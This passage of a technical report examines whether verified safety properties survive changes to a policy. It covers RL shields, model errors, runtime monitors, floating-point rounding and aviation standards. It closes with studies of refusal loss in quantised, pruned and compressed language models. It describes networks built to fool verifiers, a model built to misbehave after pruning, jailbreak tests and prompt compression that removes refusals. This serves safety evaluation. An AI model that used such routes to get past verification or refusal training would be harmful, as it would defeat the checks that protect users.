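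Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged. A shield with a 5% limit may therefore override a policy whose risk was already verified at 3%.

They solve this by building the shield from recorded decisions. At first, the shield allows only the safest actions. The method then considers each recorded decision in turn and adds it if even the riskiest policy that the enlarged shield would allow stays within the limit. The order matters because an early addition can raise the risk enough to rule out a later one. For runs of limited length, an engineer can ensure that the shield never overrides a verified policy whose risk is within the limit by adding all of that policy's decisions first.

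The table shows results for policies trained for reward alone. The per-step shield allows any action that adds no more than a fixed amount of risk. The last column gives results for the shield built from recorded decisions.

| Task | Limit for the run | Risk without a shield | Zero-risk shield: actions allowed | Per-step shield: risk, actions allowed | Recorded decisions: risk, actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
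| Power management | 0.01 | 0.479 | 77.1% | 0.479, 100% | 0.010, 79.2% |
| Power management | 0.2 | 0.479 | 77.1% | 0.479, 100% | 0.097, 90.8% |
| Drone delivery | 0.05 | 0.240 | 20.7% | 0.001, 21.1% | 0.050, 25.9% |
| Drone delivery | 0.2 | 0.240 | 20.7% | 0.240, 100% | 0.200, 65.6% |

In the power management task, the per-step shield never intervened, and the risk was almost 48 times the lower limit. A shield built from recorded decisions kept the risk within the limit in every case, but on the drone it still overrode at least a third of the policy's actions, so any other property verified for that policy would need a new check.

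Heck and colleagues prove that these shields can safely keep growing between runs, but updating them during a run may not be safe. In the example with two rooms, a robot in room A could add its crashing action to the shield during the run, since that addition alone is within the limit. In another run, a robot in room B could do the same. The robot would then crash in every run, even though each update passed its check.

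### Using the verified policy's risk as a budget

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), avoids the impossibility result by requiring more information from the policy. With each action, the policy must also give a violation budget for every possible next state, which is the risk it may still take from there. The shield accepts the choice if the expected next budget is no higher than the current one and each next budget is at least the smallest risk achievable from its state. In the example with two rooms, a policy that starts with a budget of 0.5 could assign 1 to room A and 0 to room B. This commits it to the safe action in room B before the coin toss. In a finite model, these rules guarantee safety without ruling out any safe policy.

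An ordinary network does not output budgets, but an engineer with a model-checked policy can use the risks that the model checker computed for that policy in each state. In the four-state example at the start of this report, the verified policy's risk of ending in "empty" was 0.14 from state 0, 0.2 from state 1, 0 from "goal" and 1 from "empty". The verified action in state 0 has an expected next budget of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.14, which equals the current budget, so the shield allows it. If a modified policy proposes the other action, the expected next budget is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.68, which exceeds the current budget, so the shield falls back on the verified action.

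This shield never overrides the verified policy, and no modified policy behind it can have a higher risk than the verified policy. But it has to store a budget for every state, as well as the verified action wherever it might reject the modified one, much as the ACAS Xu safety net kept the table entries for boxes where the networks might be wrong. If the modification was meant to save memory, this storage may use up most of the saving.

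### When the model's probabilities are wrong

Suppose the risk of falling off the bridge is 0.005 in the model but 0.02 in reality. A shield with a limit of 0.01 allows the crossing, and the robot falls twice as often as the limit permits, even though the shield's computation is correct for the model. This problem affects every closed-loop guarantee in the report so far, because reachable sets and induced Markov chains are also computed from a model.

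A small sample can easily produce such an error. If the true risk is 0.02, there is a 9% chance that 200 trial crossings will include at most one fall, which gives an estimate of 0.005 or less. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use an interval for each probability instead of a single estimate. For one fall in 200 crossings, the 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028. Their shield uses the worst probabilities within the intervals at every step, so it would forbid this crossing. If the true risk were 0.005, the engineer would need far more data to show that crossing is acceptable. With 10 falls in 2,000 crossings, for example, the upper end of the interval is about 0.009.

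If the intervals contain all the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield provably stays within the risk limit. A model with many transitions needs wider intervals than these, because the 95% confidence has to cover every transition at once.

They tested the method on versions of three simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields built from single estimates often broke the limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields stayed within it, but with few samples they earned less reward, and sometimes the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The theorem is a better reason to trust the method than the measured safety rates, which are weak evidence on their own because each evaluation used only 15 episodes and three random seeds.

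The method still needs to know in advance which transitions are possible, or the smallest probability that a possible transition can have, because no number of samples can show that an event never happens. It also needs samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. Collecting them on a real bridge could involve 10 falls. Collecting them in a simulator avoids the falls, but the intervals then describe the simulator. If the simulated bridge is less slippery than the real one, more samples only narrow the intervals around the wrong value.

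### Shields that learn their model during use

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement to collect the data beforehand. The system estimates the transition probabilities while the policy is learning and, by default, recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. Early on, the intervals around these estimates are wide, so almost every action looks unsafe. As data comes in, the intervals narrow and the shield can allow more actions.

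A shield that blocks every uncertain action may prevent the system from collecting the data needed to establish that some of those actions are safe. The system therefore takes a random action in 5% of steps, bypassing the shield. This helped it find better routes in two of the five test environments, but the shield does not fully protect the system during training as a result.

The shield looks a fixed number of steps ahead and allows an action if the risk over those steps can stay below 5%. Its lookahead had a large effect in two environments. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping at each of its 100 steps. In "gravity", it has to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing.

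| Lookahead (steps) | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

The agent still took the dangerous road with a lookahead of 75 steps. Even a longer lookahead would not prevent every failure. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task with 20-step episodes, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe under the default settings, despite the 5% threshold. The shield does not account for risk already taken, and when no action meets the threshold, it allows the actions closest in risk to the safest one available.

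More cautious estimates did not always produce safer policies. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent may find a mediocre route early and visit it often, which narrows the intervals along it. The route then looks safer than a better one the agent has not explored, so the shield keeps the agent on the mediocre route.

The method assumes that the engineer knows which transitions are possible and that the environment does not change. If a bridge ices over in winter, a shield trained on summer data would have narrow intervals around the summer risk, which no longer applies.

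### Delays, sensor errors and weak brakes

Physical models can be wrong in other ways. In the braking example, the shield let the car continue to a point 45 metres from the obstacle because it could stop in 40. If the brake command takes half a second to have any effect, the car first travels another 10 metres at full speed and needs 50 metres to stop. If the distance sensor reads 6 metres too high, the car is actually 39 metres away. On a wet road where it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 67 metres. In each case the car hits the obstacle, although the shield follows its rules exactly.

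If the engineer knows the largest possible errors, the shield can allow for them. With a delay of up to half a second, a sensor error of up to 6 metres and braking of at least 3 metres per second squared, the shield should require a measured distance of at least 10 + 6 + 67 = 83 metres at this speed. The guarantee then holds within those bounds, but the car has to start braking much earlier, even on a dry road with a perfect sensor.

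### Checking the model while the system runs

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method for detecting when a real system departs from its verified model. The method starts from a model already proved safe and uses a theorem prover to derive conditions that a small program can check while the system runs. As long as these conditions hold, the safety result provably applies to the current run.

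Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let m be its capacity, x the current level, f the flow into the tank and ε the longest time allowed between two control decisions. The verified model permits any flow up to 1 litre per second in either direction, provided that

f ≤ (m − x) / ε

With a capacity of 10 litres, a level of 9 and decisions at least every 2 seconds, the inflow can be at most 0.5 litres per second. ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor:

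- The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valve. If a neural network proposes 0.8 litres per second, the monitor rejects it and a verified fallback takes over. This part works much like a shield.
- The model monitor compares successive measurements with the model. After t seconds, the level should be x + f·t. If it has reached 9.9 litres after one second at 0.5 litres per second, when the model predicts 9.5, something is wrong with the valve, the sensor or the model. The monitor also fails if more than ε seconds have passed, so it detects a late control decision.
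- The prediction monitor checks whether a command would still be safe if the real system deviated from the model by up to a stated amount. If the true flow can exceed the command by 0.1 litres per second, a command of 0.5 could bring the level to 10.2 litres in 2 seconds, so the largest safe command is 0.4.

The model monitor can detect a deviation only after it has happened, by which time the tank may already have overflowed. The prediction monitor is meant to leave enough margin for the fallback to work, which it can do only if the deviation has a known limit. Mitsch and Platzer state that no safety guarantee is possible for a system that can be arbitrarily far from its model.

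*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex with Simplex, an older design that also switches from an unverified controller to a fallback. ModelPlex derives its monitors from the verified model, proves them correct and checks the physical behaviour as well as the commands.

An exact model would trigger the fallback at every ripple in the tank, so a practical one has to include normal sensor errors and disturbances. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, extend the method to cases where the monitor cannot observe the true state or the true effect of a command. They also prove that a bad command is always recoverable, because the fallback replaces it before it has any effect. For a physical deviation, the proof requires the fallback to act from the moment the deviation begins, but a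 real monitor may not detect it until the next measurement.

These monitors work well for models that rule some behaviour out, since a single observation of that behaviour proves the model wrong. They are much less useful when the error is in a probability. A single fall from the bridge is consistent with a risk of either 0.005 or 0.02 per crossing. Over 200 crossings, the lower risk means one fall on average and the higher risk means four, so the evidence that the model was wrong would be the accidents the shield was meant to prevent.

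## Rounding, order of operations and compiled code

A policy can violate a property that was proved about it even when its weights are unchanged and the model of the environment is accurate. Most proofs assume exact real numbers, but a processor rounds after almost every step. The same weights can therefore produce slightly different scores on two machines, or on one machine at different times. In most trained networks these differences are tiny and matter only where two actions have almost equal scores, but someone can build a network whose behaviour depends entirely on them.

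### Why the order of addition matters

Most neural network software uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. Double precision, the 64-bit format, has 53 significant digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion, but the next number it can represent after that is 2⁵³ + 2. A processor that rounds down therefore computes 2⁵³ + 1 as 2⁵³. Szász and colleagues use this to show that the result of a sum can depend on the order:

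(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

In the first calculation, rounding removes the 1 before the subtraction. The result also depends on the number format. The expression 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, computed from left to right, is 0 in single precision (32-bit) and 1 in double precision.

Each unit in a network adds up many products, and the network's definition does not specify the order. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time. The order a machine uses depends on its processor and memory, the linear algebra library, the machine learning framework and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). A graphics processor (GPU) also divides the work among many threads, whose timing varies. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) notes that even repeated runs on the same GPU can give different outputs.

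A compiler can also change the result by merging a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds only once. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. Rounding the product, 1.0201, to 1.02 before subtracting gives 0, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0001.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues define the deployed network as a function r(x; θ, E), where x is the input, θ the weights and E the environment it runs in. E includes the number format, the hardware, the software optimisations, the order of operations and any randomness in that order. If the order can vary between runs, r(x; θ, E) is the set of all outputs with non-zero probability.

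A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the network computed in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network could produce. A verifier that calculates in exact arithmetic is only theoretically sound, unless the deployed network also runs in exact arithmetic.

Many verifiers rely on interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. After every operation, the verifier rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. Szász and colleagues prove that the final interval always contains the exact result. The interval also contains the processor's result if the verifier and the processor add in the same fixed order, with the same precision and rounding rules. If the processor's order is unknown or varies, the interval can miss a possible result.

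The sum above shows how this happens. A verifier that computes (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 never rounds, so its interval contains only 1. A processor that computes (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gets 0, which is outside the interval. If the verifier uses the processor's order instead, its interval runs from 0 to 2 and contains both results.

A verifier could solve this by using the order of addition that gives the lowest possible result for the lower bound and the order that gives the highest for the upper bound, but no simple rule finds these orders. Szász and colleagues prove that adding the largest numbers first does not always work, whether or not the rule takes account of sign, and they suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. More elaborate methods, such as those using zonotopes, have the same weakness because they reduce to interval arithmetic when they add constants.

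Szász and colleagues also tested eight verifiers on digit classifiers they had built to behave differently in different environments. One classifier was 98.11% accurate in double precision and 0.11% accurate in single precision, and another did the reverse. Three others behaved differently depending on the order of addition. With one library on an ordinary processor, one of these was 98.11% accurate on images given one at a time and 0.11% accurate on images given in batches of ten.

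All eight verifiers missed the dependence on precision and the hardest of the three dependences on order, although none of the environments tested had triggered the latter. Four also missed an easier order dependence that did occur on a GPU.

These results prove that a deployed network can differ almost completely from the one in the proof, but they are not evidence that this happens by accident. The risk is greatest for someone who accepts a network from an untrusted supplier because a verifier approved it.

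### How much rounding affects ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already shown that rounding could invalidate proofs about networks that nobody had tampered with. They adjusted an image's brightness until a verifier could only just prove that no perturbation within a small limit would change the network's answer. They then found a perturbation within that limit that did change the answer when the network ran in the machine learning library PyTorch. The five convolution routines they considered had different rounding errors, so they had to search for failures for each one separately.

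Such failures require a margin very close to zero. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for them in three image classifiers, using a certifier that makes no rounding errors but assumes that the network also makes none. The search found false certificates for all three classifiers, but only for perturbations between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size. It found none for any test image at sizes of 0.141 to 0.3, the range that would interest the certifier's users.

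Murray then altered the digit classifier to make its rounding errors about a million times larger. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered classifier of colour images, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false. The certifier could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals because it does not examine the arithmetic.

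*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) provides a little evidence about control policies too. Manino and colleagues translated a set of verification problems into C programs. The networks included policies for balancing a pole, flying in formation and docking a spacecraft. In 208 of the problems, verifiers had found an input that violated the property. The C program failed on the same input in all but two of these, and neither exception involved a control policy. Manino and colleagues had no similar way to check the properties that verifiers had proved, so the number of proofs that fail for the C programs is unknown.

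The margin argument from the section on equivalence applies to rounding in the braking example. In single precision, rounding can change the score by less than 0.0000002, while the margin is at least 0.02. Even 16-bit floating-point arithmetic would change the score by less than 0.0015, so the car still brakes wherever the specification requires it.

Near-ties, which are common in ACAS Xu, are harder to deal with because two processors could issue different advisories for the same input. Such differences could also affect a probability that a model checker computed from the network's actions on the engineer's computer. If the aircraft's processor chooses a different action in even one reachable state, the probability was computed for a different chain from the one the aircraft follows. The engineer can avoid this by running the network on the aircraft's processor to build the chain, as long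 as that processor always adds numbers in the same order.

### Certificates that include rounding errors

To apply the margin argument to a whole region of inputs, an engineer needs a limit on the rounding error that holds at every input in the region. Murray adds such a limit to a fast type of certificate based on a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the margin changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. If the margin at an input is m and a perturbation can move the input by at most r, the network's answer cannot change if m is greater than L × r.

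A larger L would not be enough to cover rounding, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant for the exact network and subtracts the rounding errors separately. The certificate is valid if

m − L·r − (E₀ + E₁) > 0

where m is now the margin between the scores that the processor computes, E₀ limits the rounding error in that margin, and E₁ limits the error at any other input within distance r. The argument needs both limits because it starts with the processor's scores at one input, moves to the exact scores to apply L, and then returns to the processor's scores at the other input. For example, if m is 0.5, L is 1.2 and r is 0.3, then L × r is 0.36 and the two errors together must be less than 0.14.

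Murray computes these limits layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error from earlier layers and adds some of its own. When a unit adds n products, ignoring a minute term for numbers close to zero, the error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values)

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. This limit holds for any order of addition, so the certificate remains valid when the order varies. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, although that version of the proof covers only one fixed order and the extension to other orders relies on a standard result.

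The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and replaced part of the worst-case calculation with measurements from those runs.

| Task | Assuming exact arithmetic | For single precision | For single precision, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
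| Colour images | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle physics | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

Murray attributes the loss on colour images to the size of the inputs relative to the permitted perturbation, a ratio of 207 for colour images and 35 for the characters. Network size does not explain the loss, since the 62-class network has the same architecture and lost only 1.16 points. The particle physics task is the closest to a control problem because it has only 28 inputs. Its loss was 0.42 points with 128 units per layer and 5.93 with 1,024, so a small controller would probably lose little.

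The new certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches. It certified nothing for the deliberately altered networks or in 16-bit arithmetic, where its error limits become too large to be useful. Murray's theory does not yet cover merged instructions, specialised accelerator hardware or activation functions that introduce their own rounding, such as tanh. The certifier is a Python program that has not been verified.

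### Verifying the program itself

Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network, using existing software-engineering tools that find bugs or prove their absence. These tools follow the rules of floating-point arithmetic and can account for details that the ONNX exchange format does not specify, such as the order of operations.

Manino and colleagues give an example of an error that only this kind of analysis would find. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases, but in single precision it sometimes does. Its value is 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. A proof that a controller's output never falls as an input rises could therefore be correct for the exact function but wrong for the program.

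Eight software verifiers were tested on 912 C programs whose correct answers were known or well supported. The programs ranged from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so roughly a fifth of their answers were wrong. The tools had difficulty with anything larger than a single layer.

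Some of the programs call mathematical functions such as tanh, whose exact results depend on the library. Manino and colleagues gave the tools explicit code for these functions, but this made little difference. The tools have improved over the years, though not steadily. Most improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark.

For now, an engineer could use these tools to check an activation function or a single layer, but not to certify a whole controller. Even a correct proof about C code would depend on the compiler preserving the code's arithmetic.

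### Fixed-point arithmetic and a fixed order

An engineer can also choose arithmetic that is easier to verify. A fixed-point chip adds integers, which gives the same result in any order if no partial sum goes out of range. If a chip caps its running total at 127, however, 100 + 50 − 60 gives 67 from left to right, but 90 if the chip subtracts 60 before adding 50. Storing the running total in enough bits prevents this.

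Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to make verification sound in practice, and Jia and Rinard likewise recommend quantised networks. With either approach, the verifier can analyse the same integer calculation that the chip performs. An earlier proof about the exact network still does not carry over.

An engineer who keeps floating-point numbers can instead make the machine add in the same order every time. Interval arithmetic is then practically sound, as long as the verifier follows that order exactly. This should be fairly easy for a small controller on one processor core. But a new library version, a different compiler setting or a larger batch size could change the order, so the engineer must treat each of these as a change to the verified policy.

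It is much harder for large networks on GPUs. Yao and colleagues point out that developers would have to give up the chip makers' optimised libraries, redesign many parallel calculations by hand, and restrict hardware designed to run operations in varying orders.

### Checking a computation on someone else's machine

When a network runs on rented hardware, the user may not be able to tell whether the provider ran the agreed network at all. The provider might have substituted a smaller model or used fewer bits to save money. Rerunning the network and demanding an identical output would not work, because two honest machines can disagree. TAO, the system that Yao and colleagues built, accepts differences within set limits:

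1. The model's owner publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the weights and the sequence of operations, along with error limits for each operation.
2. The provider runs the network and posts the result with a fingerprint of its own.
3. Anyone can rerun the network and challenge the result within a set period. If nobody does, the result stands.
4. After a challenge, the provider divides the calculation into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose output differs by too much. They repeat this until only one operation remains. With 4,096 operations and eight parts per round, this takes four rounds.
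5. The system checks that operation against a theoretical limit on rounding error or, if this is inconclusive, asks a committee to rerun it and vote using a stricter limit based on measurements.

Yao and colleagues obtained the stricter limits by running the networks on four types of GPU. For language models and similar networks, these limits were 100 to 1,000 times stricter than the theoretical ones. A dishonest provider could hide deliberate changes inside a loose limit. When TAO used only the theoretical limits, up to 2.4% of attacks on an eight-billion-parameter language model succeeded. With the measured limits, no attack succeeded and TAO rejected no honest result. Normal runs of that model took 0.3% longer.

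The measured limits are not proven, so an honest result from a new type of processor might exceed them. TAO also requires public weights, a challenger with about as much computing power as the provider, and a committee with an honest majority. It checks operations one by one and does not calculate how large their combined error could be by the end of the network, so an accepted result comes with no limit on the total error that an engineer could compare with a safety margin. The delay for challenges makes TAO unsuitable for a controller that has to act immediately. It is better suited to checking afterwards whether a provider ran the agreed network.

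### Trained and implemented models in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes between the trained model, which is the network as it comes out of training, and the inference model, which is the version that runs on an aircraft. Its guidance lists verification of the learning process, implementation of the trained model and verification of the inference model as separate steps. A manufacturer that has verified the trained model therefore still has to verify the version it installs, after any conversion to another number format, library or processor.

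The aviation industry is writing a more detailed standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, has worked on the subject since 2019. The committee's presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Under that approach, good average accuracy in training would not be enough to qualify the installed program.

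The standard is behind schedule. A first ballot in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The first edition will also leave out many of the policies discussed here. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. The systems must also be rated level C or less critical on aviation's scale, which runs from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (a failure would not affect safety). A network trained to copy the ACAS Xu table learns in a permitted way, so it could qualify at those levels, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning could not. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second edition, and EUROCAE plans to publish a report by 30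 June 2027 on what the standard would need to add. EASA has included reinforcement learning in a proposed new issue of its guidance. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation.

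## Language models changed after safety testing

The verifiers described so far cannot handle a network with billions of weights that accepts any text as input, and nobody has managed to write "does not help with crimes" as a formal specification. Developers instead test large language models by sending them hundreds or thousands of harmful requests and counting how many they refuse. If a model refuses all of 1,000 requests, developers can be 95% confident that it would answer fewer than 0.3% of requests drawn in the same way. They learn much less about other kinds of requests.

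A developer who changes such a model is therefore usually left with a measurement of a different model rather than a broken proof. Arguments from margins and reachable states need a proved bound to start from, so they don't help here, and the developer has to test the changed model again.

### Quality scores after quantisation

People who run language models on their own computers mostly use quantised copies. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, reports that they often check these copies for quality first and safety later, if at all. To test whether good quality scores justify skipping safety tests, Kadadekar compared 51 versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. Many used the GGUF formats, which are popular for local use. Another 11 were 4-bit copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to choose the rounded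 weights.

Quality scores did not reliably predict safety. Each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. In nine versions, the main quality score changed by no more than 2 percentage points while refusals of harmful requests dropped by at least 10. Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ copies. In the clearest case, Llama 3.2 3B with GPTQ, the quality score did not change while the refusal rate fell by 21 points. The largest drop in refusal rate, 68 points, was in the 1B model with GPTQ. A careful engineer might have caught that problem, because the model's quality score rose by 8 points, which should look suspicious after a loss of precision.

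Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found smaller changes in both directions. One experiment supplied the first few words of a compliant reply and measured how often the model continued with harmful content. According to an automated judge, the original Qwen2.5-3B did so for 18.0% of requests and its 4-bit copy for 24.2%. Human labellers found an increase of 19 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. The other experiment used 400 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of them and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. A third model showed no significant change in either experiment.

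The two studies even disagree about the same model and method. With GPTQ, Llama 3.2 3B refused far fewer harmful requests in Kadadekar's tests, but in Kaya's its compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5 points. The difference in prompts may explain part of this. Kaya's other experiments suggest that the direction of the change also depends on the particular rounding errors a conversion tool makes, so two tools that both produce "4-bit GPTQ" copies could push the same model in opposite directions. When Kaya shuffled the errors within small groups of weights, or replaced them with random noise of the same size, the changes in behaviour averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the estimated shift, although neither reversed shift was significant on its own. Halving or doubling the errors changed the shift roughly in proportion.

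Quality checks may also miss changes in safety behavior. The half-size errors hardly affected Llama's ability to predict text, but its rate of compliance with jailbreaks was already 5.8 points lower.

Both studies found little net change with Q4_K_M, a common GGUF format of about 4 bits, though Kadadekar rejected one of the six models in that format. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) finds similar disagreement in earlier work. In that work, moderate rounding after training sometimes made models harder to jailbreak and heavy rounding made them easier to jailbreak, while methods that train a model with the rounding in place tended to weaken its safety.

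### Changed answers behind a stable average

A model can keep the same refusal rate but refuse different requests. Kaya's 8-bit copies had average rates statistically indistinguishable from the originals', but only 7–35% of the copies' replies exactly matched the originals', and the judge's verdict changed for 3–10% of prompts.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in these tests it always used the token with the highest score. If "Sorry" and "Sure" have nearly equal scores at the start of a reply, a tiny change in the weights can swap them, as with the near-ties in ACAS Xu, and the rest of the reply follows from that first word. The changed model may comply with some prompts it used to refuse and refuse others it used to comply with, so the changes can largely cancel out in the average.

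In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful prompts to six models before and after compression. They report how many decisions changed and how many refusals disappeared, and the difference is the number of new refusals. The table shows the results for 4-bit copies.

| Model | Decisions changed | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Net change in refusals |
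|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21 | 5 | 16 | +11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 22 | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Li and colleagues tested each model with two levels of rounding and two of pruning, for a total of 24 combinations. The number of refusals fell in six, stayed the same in six and rose in 12, which doesn't support their conclusion that compression systematically weakens safety. Their way of detecting refusals is also crude. It counts any reply that contains a word such as "sorry", "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, even if the reply gives harmful instructions along with a warning.

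Still, each lost refusal involves a request that a tester had already marked as safe. The average result may be enough for someone choosing a model for general use, but a developer who tested 50 particular requests because answering any of them would be disastrous has to run all 50 again, even on an 8-bit copy of the model.

### Pruned models

Pruning can badly affect one model's behaviour and leave another's almost unchanged. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, pruned three models and asked each 12,148 questions about people from different age, religious and other groups. The questions do not give enough information to answer them, so the right choice is "unknown". One of the two wrong choices fits a stereotype.

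Wanda prunes a model by scoring each weight by its size multiplied by the typical strength of its input, then removing the lowest-scoring weights. With half its weights removed, Mistral 7B chose the stereotyped answer 52% of the time, up from 28%, while its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3.5%. At the same level of pruning, perplexity rose by 47% in Gemma 2 9B and 28% in Phi-3.5 mini, but both chose stereotyped answers about as often as before. Choosing the pruned model with the best perplexity would therefore have meant choosing Mistral, whose rate of stereotyped answers had nearly doubled.

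Rath and Maliakkal also report that, with 70% of weights removed, 48–59% of the questions that had never produced a stereotyped answer now did so at least once in five attempts. They interpret this as new bias. But at that level of removal the three models chose the stereotype 33–41% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. A model that guessed independently on every attempt would choose it at least once in five for 87% of questions. The Mistral result at 50% is much better evidence of bias because it is well above chance.

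In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for refusals. They gave 420 harmful inputs to LLaVA 1.6 13B, which takes images and text, and sorted its replies into three groups.

| Version | Coherent refusal | Incoherent reply | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 10% pruned | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
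| 20% pruned | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% |
| 30% pruned | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| 4-bit | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

When pruning increased from 30% to 50%, refusals fell by almost a third, but so many replies became incoherent that harmful compliance fell too. The 50% version gave the fewest harmful answers of the six versions but also the fewest refusals, so its safety ranking depends on which of the two a test counts. The 4-bit copy behaved much like the version with 30% of its weights removed. It probably saves more memory, since Rath and Maliakkal found that setting individual weights to zero saved neither storage nor time on the hardware they used.

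*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone can deliberately build a model that behaves normally until a user prunes it.

### Compressed prompts

A change can remove most of a model's refusals without altering any of its weights. To handle long texts with less computation, some systems use a second network, an encoder, to turn the text into a short series of vectors, which the language model receives in place of the words. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, compressed whole requests this way and measured how often four models refused the harmful ones.

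| Model | Refusals, ordinary text | Refusals, compressed text |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2% | 36.5% |

Developers train these encoders to preserve the meaning of a text, but that training doesn't reward them for preserving whatever triggers a refusal. In the two models that Nguyen and Lin examined internally, a pattern of activity that normally accompanies refusal disappeared when harmful requests arrived in compressed form. Adding a correction to the vectors brought refusals back almost to their original rate. Kaya and Kadadekar found that measurements of this kind predicted behaviour poorly in quantised models, so such measurements may be useful only when the effect is very large.

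These figures come from a stress test and do not estimate what happens in normal use, because most real systems compress a long document and leave the user's question as ordinary text. Nguyen and Lin also counted refusals rather than harmful answers, and a model that misinterprets a compressed request may neither refuse it nor give useful help.

### Fine-tuned models

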